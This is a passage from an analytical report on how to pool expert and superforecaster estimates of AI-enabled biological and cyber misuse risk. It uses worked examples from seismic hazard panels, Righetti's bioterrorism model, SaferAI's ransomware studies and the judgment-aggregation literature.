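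This is good evidence against elaborate weights, especially for epidemics, where there is no record of past accuracy to fit them to. But it doesn't help in choosing between a simple average of the 78 people and a simple average of the three groups, since both use equal weights.

### Letting the answers set the weights

A hierarchical model is a compromise between the two pools. It assumes that each person's answer is the sum of a common value, a deviation shared by that person's group, and a private deviation. The analyst estimates how much the groups vary (the between-group variance, B) and how much people vary within a group (the within-group variance, W), then gives a group of n people a weight proportional to

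1 ÷ (B + W/n)

If the groups don't really differ, B is zero and the weights are the headcounts. If they differ a lot, B is much larger than W/n and the weights are almost equal. This is the earlier formula with B in place of r − b and W in place of 1 − r, but the analyst can estimate B and W from the answers to a single question, without knowing what eventually happened.

For probabilities this small, it makes sense to work with logarithms. Suppose 1%, 0.1% and 3% are the groups' geometric means, and that individual answers vary with a standard deviation of 1.4 powers of ten, about what a real survey of specialists and superforecasters suggests. The calculation then has four steps:

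1. The base-10 logarithms of the three group results, in percent, are 0, −1 and 0.48, and their variance is 0.57.
2. Some of that variance comes from chance in who took part. W is 1.4², or 1.96, and dividing it by each headcount and averaging gives 0.11.
3. Subtracting 0.11 from 0.57 leaves B = 0.46.
4. The formula gives the specialists 37% of the weight, the superforecasters 34% and the machine learning researchers 29%, and the pooled estimate is 0.62%.

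With 89 superforecasters, the model's pooled estimate is 0.58%. The person-weighted geometric mean would have fallen from 0.60% to 0.26%, so the model removes most of the effect of recruitment, though headcount still has some influence.

B is hard to estimate because the analyst has only three group results. If the groups were a random sample from a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the standard deviation of the group results would run from about half the estimate to more than six times it. With 89 superforecasters, values across that interval give pooled estimates from about 0.4% to 0.7%. The uncertainty in the pooled estimate itself is much larger. In the original case, a standard method that allows for having only three groups gives a 95% interval from about 0.01% to 40%.

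The assumption that the groups are a random sample of possible communities is also doubtful. Organizers chose biosecurity specialists, machine learning researchers and superforecasters because each group knows something different, so a risk manager may not want the average across all the communities that organizers could have asked.

An analyst can do somewhat better by estimating B from many questions that the same groups answered, but the right value may vary from one question to another, as the gaps between groups did in the 2022 tournament. The analyst can instead choose a few plausible values of B and report the result for each, using the model mainly to show how much the result depends on whether each person or each group counts equally.

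### What published panels do

Most panels report group medians side by side and leave readers to combine them. The 2025 biosecurity survey by Williams and colleagues gives separate medians for the specialists and the superforecasters, and its headline figures come from the specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which again surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public as separate groups.

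Reporting groups separately still involves some pooling, because someone has to decide who belongs in each group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) summarizes the views of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy as those of one "median expert". This pools several communities and weights each person equally, so the result would change if the organizers recruited more economists and fewer computer scientists. Parry and colleagues give separate medians for their three groups, but their headline forecasts are medians of all 77 respondents, so each virologist counts as much as each superforecaster.

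The 2026 economic survey combines 27 people who work at AI companies and 25 who work on AI policy into one group of "AI experts", for ease of presentation. In a scenario of rapid AI progress, the median forecast of annual US growth in the late 2040s was 3.5% among economists, 5.3% among AI experts and 4.0% among superforecasters. Weighting these medians by group size gives an average of 4.2%, and weighting them equally gives 4.3%. If the industry and policy people counted as two groups, each with a median of 5.3%, the equally weighted average would be 4.5%. Merging them therefore changes the average more than the choice between weighting by size and weighting equally. Both effects are small because the highest median is only 1.5 times the lowest.

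Readers can make the same rough calculation for any panel that publishes its medians and headcounts. For the 2025 survey's question about an epidemic in 2028, the two medians were so close that the weights hardly matter. Readers would need the individual answers to calculate a true person-weighted median or fit a hierarchical model. If organizers published those answers anonymously, along with each respondent's fields of expertise, readers could also test other ways of dividing respondents into groups.

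## Can each group answer only the part it knows best?

An organizer can give each group only the part of the question it knows best, and assessments of earthquake risk at nuclear plants have worked roughly this way for decades. For AI misuse, the difficulty is finding out who knows each part best, because job titles have been a poor guide. For two detailed models of misuse, one biological and one of cyberattacks, the same people were asked about every part. The evidence favors a compromise in which everyone answers most parts, and each part gives more weight to people who have forecast it well.

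### Splitting the question

An analyst can ask separately whether AI will reach a dangerous capability, how likely harm is if it does, and how likely harm is if it does not. The answers combine by a standard rule of probability:

P(harm) = P(capability) × P(harm given capability) + P(no capability) × P(harm without it)

Suppose biosecurity specialists put the annual risk of a large epidemic at 1.5% if AI reaches the capability and 0.2% if it does not, and they give the capability a 10% chance of arriving in time. Their overall estimate is 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.2%, or 0.33%. If machine learning researchers give the capability a 60% chance, an analyst who combines that figure with the specialists' two risk estimates gets 0.6 × 1.5% + 0.4 × 0.2%, or 0.98%, about three times as high.

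These numbers are hypothetical except for the 1.5%, which was the specialists' median estimate in the 2025 biosecurity survey, assuming AI matched a team of virologists on a test. The respondents expected AI to do this years later than it did, so someone else's forecast of the capability could easily have been better.

Both groups have to mean the same thing by "capability". If machine learning researchers mean a test score while specialists mean an AI that gives an attacker real help, the formula would multiply estimates about two different events. An organizer can avoid this by defining the capability as a result that anyone can check, as the survey did.

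The probability of harm given the capability can also be split into the stages an attacker has to get through. Multiplying the chances of passing each stage gives the chance of passing them all, so 50%, 20% and 10% give 1%. Anterola and colleagues use this structure for cyberattacks. They note that the stages need not be independent, as long as each figure is the chance of passing that stage given that the attacker has passed the earlier ones. They chose their own values for illustration and would like to replace them with structured expert estimates, incident data and test results. For biology, they found the evidence too limited to support a numerical threshold.

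Their model also has a multiplier for how a company releases its AI. The multiplier is 1 if the public can use the AI through the company's servers, lower if the company restricts access, and possibly higher if anyone can download the AI. People who test AI systems can judge how effective access limits and safeguards are, but biologists have no special knowledge of this.

### How earthquake specialists divide the work

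Designers of a nuclear plant need to know how likely the ground beneath it is to shake harder than a given level. In much of the eastern United States, strong earthquakes are too rare for this to be estimated directly. Two large studies in the 1980s used expert judgment to estimate the hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern states, and their results differed significantly, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*. In the mid-1990s the commission, the Department of Energy and an electricity industry institute sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, or SSHAC, to recommend how such studies should use experts.

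The committee published its guidelines in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997). After reviewing past studies, it concluded that differences in results usually came more from how the studies had used their experts than from technical disagreements. *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998), a shorter article, explains this finding.

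Earthquake hazard studies divide the work between two groups of specialists. Source specialists judge where earthquakes can start, how often they happen and how large they can be. Ground-motion specialists judge how strongly the ground will shake at a given distance from an earthquake of a given size. NRC's *Seismic Activities Related to the Process for the Ongoing Assessment* describes how separate projects produced the source model and the ground-motion model for the central and eastern United States, both under the committee's guidelines.

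Each project presents its conclusions as a logic tree of rival models, each with a weight. A Hazard Input Document then supplies the tree for the final calculation. As defined in the NRC's glossary, this document contains every branch and weight but none of the reasons for them, so the analyst who combines the two parts doesn't have to judge either one again.

A simplified example shows how the panels' answers combine. Suppose the source panel gives a 70% weight to one earthquake per century near the plant and a 30% weight to two. The ground-motion panel gives equal weight to two models, one in which 1% of such earthquakes would shake the plant too hard and one in which 5% would. Each cell of the table gives the annual chance of excessive shaking, with the combined weight in brackets.

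| | 1% of earthquakes shake too hard | 5% of earthquakes shake too hard |
|---|---|---|
| One earthquake per century | 0.01% (35%) | 0.05% (35%) |
| Two earthquakes per century | 0.02% (15%) | 0.10% (15%) |

The weighted average is 0.039% a year, or about once in 2,600 years. The table also shows the full range, 0.01% to 0.10%, and how much of it comes from each panel. The two panels' answers can be combined because the source panel describes earthquakes by size and distance, which the ground-motion panel uses to predict shaking.

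The analyst can then update one half without redoing the other. In a recent report on one site, NRC staff replaced an older ground-motion model with a newer one and kept the existing source model. Misuse estimates could benefit even more from separate updates, since AI capabilities change every few months while the difficulty of starting an epidemic changes much more slowly.

Someone still has to take responsibility for the whole. In the most elaborate kind of study, Budnitz and colleagues give this job to a "technical facilitator/integrator", usually two or three people who between them know the earth science, the hazard calculation and how to question experts. The integrator runs the workshops and produces the combined result, which is meant to represent the range of views in the whole informed technical community, of which the panel is only a sample. The experts only have to agree that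 the combined distribution describes the community fairly, which is much easier than agreeing about earthquakes.

This aim affects how much weight each expert's view gets. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity would happen throughout the northeastern United States. With equal weights on a panel of five, that view would get a fifth of the total. If the panel agrees that only one specialist in a hundred holds such a view, the integrator can give it a weight of one in a hundred. Budnitz and colleagues think equal weights make sense only if the experts are equally well informed and credible, and either independent or about equally dependent on one another. The workshops try to create those conditions by giving everyone the same data and arguments.

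The committee also separated knowing a subject from judging the evidence about it. A panel member's job is to evaluate all the models, and they speak as the proponent of a single model only to explain it to the others. The 2018 guidelines list "resource experts" and "proponent experts" as separate roles, along with a peer review panel that follows the work.

Regulators and engineers have since used the guidelines in several countries, including Canada, Switzerland and Japan, so the division of labor is clearly practical. Its accuracy is much harder to check, because the shaking that matters happens once in thousands of years. AI misuse is harder to divide in one respect, because more people might attempt an attack if AI made success more likely, whereas easily shaken ground beneath a plant doesn't make an earthquake more likely to start.

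### A model of lone attackers

Luca Righetti of the research organization GovAI built the most detailed public model of biological misuse for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*. It covers only epidemics that individuals or very small groups cause deliberately, and leaves out states and larger organizations. The model multiplies six parameters:

- the number of people with a given level of education and enough money to try
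- the share of them who could complete the laboratory work under good conditions
- the share of those who would also overcome the obstacles outside the laboratory, including law enforcement
- the share who would actually try in a given year
- the chance that a release causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti estimates the first four parameters separately for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and everyone else. The table shows the values without new AI help. Where two figures appear, the second is the value if AI raises the share of the graduates who can do the laboratory work by ten percentage points and helps with planning, and there are no new safeguards. The last column gives Righetti's rating of the available evidence.

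| Parameter | Biology doctorates | Graduates | Others | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | High |
| Laboratory success | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% | Low |
| Success outside the laboratory | 67% | 26% | 26% | Medium |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 | Low |
| Release causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | Low |
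| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | High |

The report's tables label the third row as the share who would be "caught or stopped", but the model's results make sense only if the figures are success rates. The executive summary also gives 33% where the later tables give 26%.

Multiplying the first four rows for people with doctorates gives 150,000 × 20% × 67% × 0.3 per million, or about 0.006 successful attempts a year. Graduates add 0.0016 and everyone else adds 0.0005. The total is 0.0081, and a fifth of these successful attempts would cause an epidemic, so the annual risk is 0.16%. With AI help, the same steps give 1.1%. Righetti's figures of 0.15% and 1.05% differ slightly because they come from 100,000 simulations in which each parameter varies over a range. The 90% interval runs from 0.02% to 1.4% for the baseline and from 0.15% to about 13% with AI help.

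With AI help, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold because the newly capable people are much less likely to try. The share of expected successful attempts made by people with doctorates falls from about three quarters to about a fifth, and graduates account for 60%. A virologist's knowledge of what trained colleagues can do is therefore relevant to most of the baseline risk but only a minority of the risk that AI would add.

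The estimate also depends heavily on people's intentions. If AI improved laboratory success as assumed but nobody became more willing to try, the model would give about 0.7% instead of 1.1%. The report assumes that willingness doubles among graduates and others because success looks more likely, and no laboratory experiment can test that assumption.

Some parameters don't need a panel. Righetti estimates the number of people mainly from statistics on degrees and wealth, and the number of deaths from the history of natural epidemics. There was little evidence on laboratory success, and the specialists Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly about it. Some thought that even someone with a doctorate would struggle outside their own specialty, while others thought that most novices could succeed.

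Righetti split this parameter further, into how long attackers would keep trying and how likely they would be to succeed after that much effort, partly using answers from the 2025 biosecurity survey. According to the survey's median answers, 63% of the graduates who succeeded would have persisted for at least a year. The best evidence on persistence comes from the history of terrorism, and the best evidence on success after a given effort comes from laboratories, so even a single parameter can require two kinds of knowledge. Righetti in effect acted as the integrator, combining the survey with other sources to settle on 20% for people with doctorates, although the survey implied about 11%.

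### Eleven reviewers, all answering every part

Righetti then asked six subject specialists and five superforecasters to review a draft and give their own estimates. The specialists included a researcher on unconventional weapons, a biochemist, a biostatistician and a developer of AI for science, chosen partly because their published views differed. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters for the quality of their answers to the 2025 survey. Righetti advised everyone to spend about five hours and paid the specialists $1,000 and the superforecasters $400.

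Every reviewer answered every part, including those outside their own field. For each parameter and type of attacker, they gave a range that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true value. The group medians were mostly close to Righetti's own ranges.

| Parameter | Righetti's range | How the median reviewers differed |
|---|---|---|
| People with the means, "others" | 100–400 million | Superforecasters: 60–250 million |
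| Success outside the laboratory, "others" | 10–70% | Both groups lower; specialists: 5.5–40% |
| Would try in a given year, graduates | Up to 0.3 per million | Superforecasters: 0.01–1 per million |
| Release causes an epidemic | Same for all attackers | Both groups thought it depended on the attacker's training |

All the reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning, but some still gave ranges that did not overlap. Righetti found that each group's uncertainty was much larger than the differences between the groups.

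The largest of those differences was about intentions, where the superforecasters' upper figure for graduates was more than three times Righetti's. Tripling that value in the table raises the annual risk from 0.16% to 0.22%. If graduates were also three times as willing in the scenario with AI help, the risk would rise from 1.1% to 2.5%. So who answers the question about intentions matters more in the scenario that worries AI developers.

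Reviewers disagreed about intentions even when they argued from general knowledge about scientists, and a doctorate in biology doesn't help much in settling that disagreement. Four thought people with technical degrees were less likely to become terrorists, for example because they tend to be better off. Two argued the opposite, and one of them suggested that cuts to science funding could radicalize researchers.

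After the reviewers entered their parameters, the online tool showed them the results that the model implied. They then gave final "all things considered" estimates, which could differ from the model's, and several did. Righetti included this step partly because multiplying a long chain of probabilities tends to give too low a result. One reviewer wrote, "I lose track of what I think as I work through". Others doubted that success outside the laboratory was a useful parameter, or said that they could not separate it from success inside. The final estimates let those reviewers give their view of the whole question. The table shows the medians.

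| | Righetti | Specialists | All 11 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual risk without new AI help | 0.15% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Annual risk with it | 1.05% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Expected deaths a year without it | 2,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Expected deaths a year with it | 14,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |

The specialists expected AI to make less difference than Righetti expected. Their median for the number of capable people rose less than fivefold, from 75,000 to 350,000. Without new AI help, the median was 0.1% for all the reviewers and 0.2% for the specialists, so the superforecasters' median must have been about 0.1% or lower.

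After everyone had answered, Righetti shared a summary of the figures and reasons and let the reviewers revise their answers. Collecting a full set of answers from each person lets a researcher compare the groups on every part and check whether a person's answers imply an overall estimate that the person believes. Righetti did not give anyone's answers more weight on the parts they knew best.

### Nine cyber experts and five simulated ones

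SaferAI, which works on AI risk management, built a similar set of models for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt gets through every step of the attack, and the economic damage from a successful attack.

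The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These experts provided estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on smaller companies. Each expert had to give figures and reasons for ten risk factors at five levels of AI ability, or 50 sets in all, which took weeks or months of part-time work. To reduce the work, the researchers didn't ask how AI would change steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success.

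They followed the IDEA protocol, whose initials stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It is a modified Delphi survey with two rounds of estimates:

1. Each expert studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and a level of confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes.
2. The experts discuss the first estimates and the reasons for them.
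3. Each expert privately revises their own estimates.
4. The organizers combine the revised estimates.

Superforecasters led the discussion and questioned the experts' reasons, but the cybersecurity experts gave all the figures. Superforecasters had nearly the opposite role on Righetti's panel, where they gave figures for everything. Having them lead the discussion uses their practice with probabilities without requiring them to know how a ransomware attack works.

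SaferAI had the same experts estimate all the parameters. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* explains that estimating one parameter helps people estimate the others in the same model. Each simulation run also draws every parameter from a single expert, so it never mixes different experts' assumptions.

The wording of the questions explains why SaferAI wants people who know both fields. For each factor, the researchers picked a task from a benchmark and asked, in effect, how likely an attacker would be to complete a step with an AI that could solve that task but nothing harder. The expert has to work out what else such an AI could do, and then what a criminal group could do with it. A machine learning researcher could answer the first half and a cybersecurity expert the second, but they would need a description of the AI that both understood, much as earthquake specialists use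 an earthquake's size and distance. According to the methodology paper, fewer people know both AI and biology than both AI and cybersecurity, because AI has less in common with biology.

Splitting the question more finely would make it easier to divide among specialists, but *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* lists several drawbacks. Experts can often judge a whole step, such as whether a state's hackers will get into a network, from experience of how such attempts turn out. If an organizer breaks that step into specific methods, the list will miss some. Experts who estimate very narrow parts may also picture different attacks, so their combined figures may not describe any attack that could really happen. SaferAI stops splitting when an expert can estimate a part and further splitting would add more error than it removes.

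For the remaining scenarios, Murray and colleagues used simulated experts. They gave the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five profiles of cybersecurity professionals with different skills and asked it for estimates with reasons. On the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one.

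The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, which could mean that the five profiles were too similar. They sometimes gave a lower figure for a more capable AI, which makes no sense if the abilities build on each other. Simulated experts might fill a gap in a panel's answers about the probability of a single step, but using them to estimate the number or size of attacks would probably lower the final estimate. Matching nine humans also doesn't prove the simulated experts are accurate, since nobody knows whether those nine were right.

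The human experts made mistakes too. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attacks that was a third of the baseline without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. If only two or three people answered each part, errors like these would have a large effect on the result.

### Three ways to assign the parts

Imagine that three groups each answer a question with three parts. All the figures are hypothetical.

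| | Machine learning researchers | Biosecurity specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches the capability | 80% | 30% | 40% |
| Annual risk if it does | 4% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Annual risk if it does not | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Overall risk implied | 3.3% | 0.59% | 0.26% |

**Every group answers every part.** Averaging the three groups' overall risks gives 1.4%. Each group's answer stays consistent, and the analyst can see where the groups disagree. But the machine learning researchers' views on epidemics count as much as the biosecurity specialists' and raise the result considerably. Budnitz and colleagues would accept equal weights here only if discussion had made the groups about equally well informed on every part.

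**Everyone answers every part, and the weights differ by part.** Suppose the analyst gives the machine learning researchers 60% of the weight on the capability question, the superforecasters 30% and the specialists 10%. On both risk questions, the specialists get 50%, the superforecasters 40% and the machine learning researchers 10%. The pooled figures are 63% for the capability and 1.35% and 0.19% for the two risks, which gives an overall risk of 0.9%. This method uses everyone's information, and readers can try other weights later. However, the weights are hard to justify, and neither Righetti nor SaferAI tried to set any.

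**Each group answers only its own part.** The machine learning researchers supply the 80%, and the specialists supply the 1.5% and 0.2%. Combining these gives an overall risk of 1.2%. This method takes the least time from each expert, which matters when 34 of 43 invited experts don't take part. But nobody outside a group can correct a mistake that its members share, and nobody considers the whole question.

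The case for the third design depends on how much better one group is than the others. Suppose the squared error of group A's average is 1, that of group B's average is b, and their errors are unrelated. An equal mix, which the analyst can use without knowing how to weight the groups, has a squared error of (1 + b)/4. Dropping group B therefore helps only if its squared error is more than three times group A's. The limit is lower if the groups tend to make the same mistakes. With an error covariance of 0.5, for example, it is 2.

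An analyst therefore needs fairly strong evidence before giving a part to one group alone. Job titles and the experts' own confidence don't provide it. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they should if they recognized that they might be wrong. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. An analyst who weighted experts by their stated certainty would give some of them extra weight for being overconfident.

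### Who should answer which part?

A first attempt at an assignment might look like this. The last column gives the evidence that the people named can judge that part.

| Part | Who should estimate it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| When AI reaches a defined capability | Machine learning researchers and forecasters with a good record on AI | Did better than superforecasters on AI benchmarks |
| Whether safeguards hold | People who test AI safeguards | No scored forecasts |
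| How many people have the means | Nobody; use statistics | Direct data |
| Whether novices succeed in a laboratory | Virologists | Direct experience |
| How many people would try | Terrorism researchers and superforecasters | No scored forecasts |
| Whether a release causes an epidemic | Epidemiologists and virologists | No scored forecasts |
| How many people would die | Epidemiologists, using past epidemics | Historical data |

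Some of the people who know a part of the question best belong to none of the three communities. Terrorism researchers and epidemiologists may count as biosecurity specialists on some panels, but a panel of molecular biologists would include neither. If an organizer assigned every biological part to the specialists, many of them would have to guess.

The row on novices is the only one about biology that anyone has tested. Virologists, the obvious group to ask, overestimated the novices in the Active Site trial by more than any other group did. Combining their forecasts with the superforecasters' would not have helped, because both groups were too high. For novices with AI, the geometric mean of the virologists' 40% and the superforecasters' 16% is 25%, which is further from the actual 5.2% than the superforecasters' figure alone.

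In Righetti's model, an error of this size would increase the estimated total risk by a smaller factor. If a panel overestimated the graduates' laboratory success by a factor of 4.5, as the virologists did for novices using only the internet, the baseline risk would rise from 0.16% to 0.27%, because graduates account for only a fifth of the 0.16%. With AI help, graduates account for 60% of the risk, and the same mistake would roughly triple the total, from 1.1% to about 3.5%.

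One trial with 17 virologists is enough reason not to let virologists answer this question alone, but not enough to exclude them, especially since chance could explain some of the differences between the groups. The people who forecast the trial best, mostly superforecasters and a few biosecurity specialists, should have the most weight on this part, and virologists should have less.

Virologists could still contribute by describing what usually goes wrong for beginners, much as resource experts in the earthquake studies explain the data to the people who judge it. SaferAI reversed these roles, with specialists giving the figures and superforecasters questioning them. That may suit cybersecurity, where specialists see many attacks succeed and fail. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a check in which the researchers changed three of the twelve baseline probabilities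 they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. Virologists rarely watch untrained people attempt laboratory work without supervision, so they have had much less chance to learn how often it fails.

Assigning AI progress to machine learning researchers holds up better, but an open forecasting crowd did about as well as one of the leading researchers. This part should therefore go to anyone with a good record on AI questions, including people outside the field. The biosecurity specialists forecast too late a date for the virology test, which suggests giving them little weight on AI progress.

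Nobody has scored forecasts about intentions, epidemics or safeguards, so there is no good reason to leave anyone out of these parts. A reasonable starting point is to weight the groups equally and report the full range of answers. Organizers could gradually replace equal weights with ones based on how well respondents forecast results that will soon be known, such as the next laboratory trial or a planned test of a company's safeguards. They should fix the rule for turning scores into weights before they see anyone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

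Asking everyone to answer every part still takes a lot of time. An organizer can reduce the burden by giving each respondent the part they seem best placed to judge and one other part chosen at random. A machine learning researcher might answer the questions about capability and intentions, which should take about an hour instead of a month. With enough respondents, every group would answer every part, so the organizer could check whether the expected experts' answers differ from everyone else's. Respondents who see only two parts can't check whether all the parts together produce a figure they believe, so the survey should also ask each of them for an overall estimate.

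## What goes wrong when the parts are put back together?

Analysts who pool the estimates for each part of a risk question and then multiply the results can get a figure far above or below everyone's overall estimate. That figure is sometimes right, because each person knew something the others did not. The gap can also come from people interpreting the same part differently, from correlated parts, or from routes to harm that nobody listed. People may also not stand by their conditional forecasts once the condition comes true.

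### One case, several answers

Suppose a machine learning researcher and a biosecurity specialist estimate the annual risk of an attack that is possible only if AI reaches a certain capability.

| | Researcher | Specialist | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reaches the capability | 80% | 10% | 45% |
| Harm if it does | 1% | 20% | 10.5% |
| Overall risk | 0.8% | 2% | 1.4% |

The two people are not far apart on the overall risk, but the pooled estimate depends heavily on the method.

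| Method | Pooled risk |
|---|---|
| Average the two overall risks | 1.4% |
| Average each part, then multiply | 4.7% |
| Take each part from the person who knows it best | 16% |
| Geometric mean of the overall risks, or of each part | 1.3% |

The 4.7% is higher than either person's own estimate because multiplying the averages includes combinations that neither person believes. There are four ways to pair a capability estimate with a harm estimate. The researcher's own pair gives 0.8% and the specialist's gives 2%. The researcher's 80% with the specialist's 20% gives 16%, and the remaining pair, 10% and 1%, gives 0.1%. The mean of all four is 4.7%. Averaging the parts assumes that being right about AI has nothing to do with being right about harm, while averaging the overall risks uses only the first two pairs and so assumes that one person is right about both.

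Sometimes 16% is the best answer. Suppose the researcher said 1% only because they didn't know the biology, and the specialist said 10% only because they hadn't followed AI. If each explained their own part to the other, both should move to about 16%, even though each started lower.

But the researcher and the specialist may mean different things by "capability". For example, the researcher may mean a good test score, and the specialist the ability to coach a beginner. If only coaching leads to attacks, the specialist's 2% overall risk implies a 2.5% chance of harm given the researcher's easier capability, because the researcher gives that capability an 80% chance and 80% of 2.5% is 2%. The two then nearly agree, and the combined estimate of 16% is far too high.

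Multiplying the averaged parts can also give a lower figure than averaging the overall risks. If one person says 80% and 20% and the other says 10% and 1%, their overall risks are 16% and 0.1%, with a mean of 8.1%. Multiplying the averaged parts still gives 4.7%. This pattern may be more common in practice, because people in the 2022 tournament who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for others.

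The geometric mean gives 1.3% whether the estimates are averaged before or after the parts are multiplied, because it uses only multiplication and a root, which can be done in either order: √(80% × 10%) × √(1% × 20%) = √(0.8% × 2%).

This consistency holds only if each person has the same weight on every part. If the researcher gets 90% of the weight on the capability and the specialist gets 90% on harm, the geometric mean of the parts gives 9.6%, while no weighting of the overall risks can give more than 2%. The plain geometric mean also gives probabilities that don't add up to 100%, with 28% for the capability and 42% for no capability. The usual correction is to rescale them so that they do. Rescaling each part gives an overall risk of 1.9%, whereas rescaling only the overall risk leaves it at 1.3%. Even when combining the parts and combining the overall risks give the same figure, that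 figure can be wrong, because the geometric mean doesn't depend on why the two people disagreed.

### Pooling premises or pooling conclusions

Philosophers and legal scholars noticed a similar problem with yes-or-no judgments. For example, three advisers might be willing to restrict an AI model only if it has a dangerous capability and that capability would lead to serious harm.

| | Has the capability | Would lead to harm | Restrict it |
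|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adviser B | Yes | No | No |
| Adviser C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority of the advisers accepts each premise, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This problem is called the discursive dilemma or the doctrinal paradox. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) describes two responses. In the premise-based procedure, the group votes on the premises and accepts whatever follows, so the advisers would restrict the model. In the conclusion-based procedure, the group votes only on the conclusion, so they would not restrict it. The conclusion-based procedure leaves the group without a view on the premises, which may be enough for a court but would not help an AI company that needs to know which safeguard to build.

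Averaging the parts is the premise-based procedure for probabilities, and averaging the overall risks is the conclusion-based one. Dietrich and List (2017) defend the first in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, arguing that people normally work out the probability of a complicated event from the probabilities of simpler ones, so a group should too. They also point out that agreement on a conclusion can be spurious. If one person estimates the two parts of a risk at 50% and 2%, and another estimates them at 5% and 20%, both put the overall risk at 1% but disagree about both parts. Averaging their estimates of each part and multiplying the results gives about 3%.

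Their argument depends on people reasoning from the parts to the whole. Someone who is sure that the overall risk is about 1%, and picks parts that multiply to 1%, has only one opinion, which is about the overall risk. If they became convinced that the capability was more likely, they would lower their figure for harm to compensate. It would be better to ask such people for their overall estimate directly than to average their parts with other people's.

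Dietrich and List also prove a result that limits how far analysts can favor each expert on their own subject. If the premises have certain logical connections, and the pooling method preserves unanimous agreement about them, then the pooled probability of each premise must be a weighted average that gives each person the same weight on every premise. For example, suppose any AI that can coach a beginner through a whole project can also pass a certain test. The researcher puts the chance that an AI can pass the test at 40% and the chance that it can coach a beginner at 30%, while the specialist puts them at 10% and 5%. An analyst who takes the test estimate from the specialist and the coaching estimate from the researcher would report 10% and 30%, which is impossible, because the coaching can't be more likely than passing the test.

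The restriction doesn't apply to the two parts in the invented case, because any probability of the capability is compatible with any probability of harm given the capability. Analysts who want to use different weights should therefore choose parts like these, each conditional on the one before it.

Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014) reach a similar recommendation in *Aggregating Causal Judgments*. Their example is an aid agency that asks two experts about famine. Both think that famine requires drought and political instability together, and that drought and instability are unrelated, but they disagree about how likely each one is. If the agency averages every probability, including the probability of both happening together, drought and instability become related in its averaged figures. They would stay unrelated only if the experts agreed on the probability of at least one of them. Geometric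 averaging does not reliably preserve this kind of agreement either.

In Bradley and colleagues' solution, the experts first agree on a causal graph, a diagram with arrows showing which factors directly affect which others. The analyst then pools the experts' probabilities for each factor, given the factors that point to it, and multiplies the results to get the probability of each combination. A climatologist can have the most weight on rainfall and a political scientist the most on conflict. The method also needs fewer probabilities from each expert. In a version of the example with four yes-or-no factors, it needs nine, compared with 15 for pooling every combination.

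For misuse, experts would have to settle whether better AI makes people more willing to attempt an attack as well as more able to carry one out. If the analyst draws a causal arrow only when most of the panel supports it, the pooled model will omit a real connection that only a minority noticed and treat the two factors as unrelated. If the analyst accepts arrows too easily, the combined diagram can contain a loop. Bradley and colleagues note that loops can't arise if the factors come in a fixed order in time. The stages of an attack mostly do, so an analyst of misuse can accept arrows that only a minority supports.

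### Parts that move together

Most current AI risk models assume that their parts are independent, and Jackson and colleagues say this is rarely justified. An AI that is good at writing malicious software, for example, is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection.

Suppose an attack has several steps, and AI is equally likely to turn out weak, with a 20% chance of success at each step, or strong, with an 80% chance. The average chance of success at each step is then 50%.

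| Steps | Multiplying the averages | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 34% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 26% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 16.4% |

The correct method is to multiply the estimates for each step separately for weak and strong AI, then average the two results. Nearly all the risk is in the case where AI is strong at every step, and multiplying the averages misses most of it. Even if every expert estimated every step perfectly, an analyst who multiplied those estimates would underestimate the risk of a five-step attack by a factor of five.

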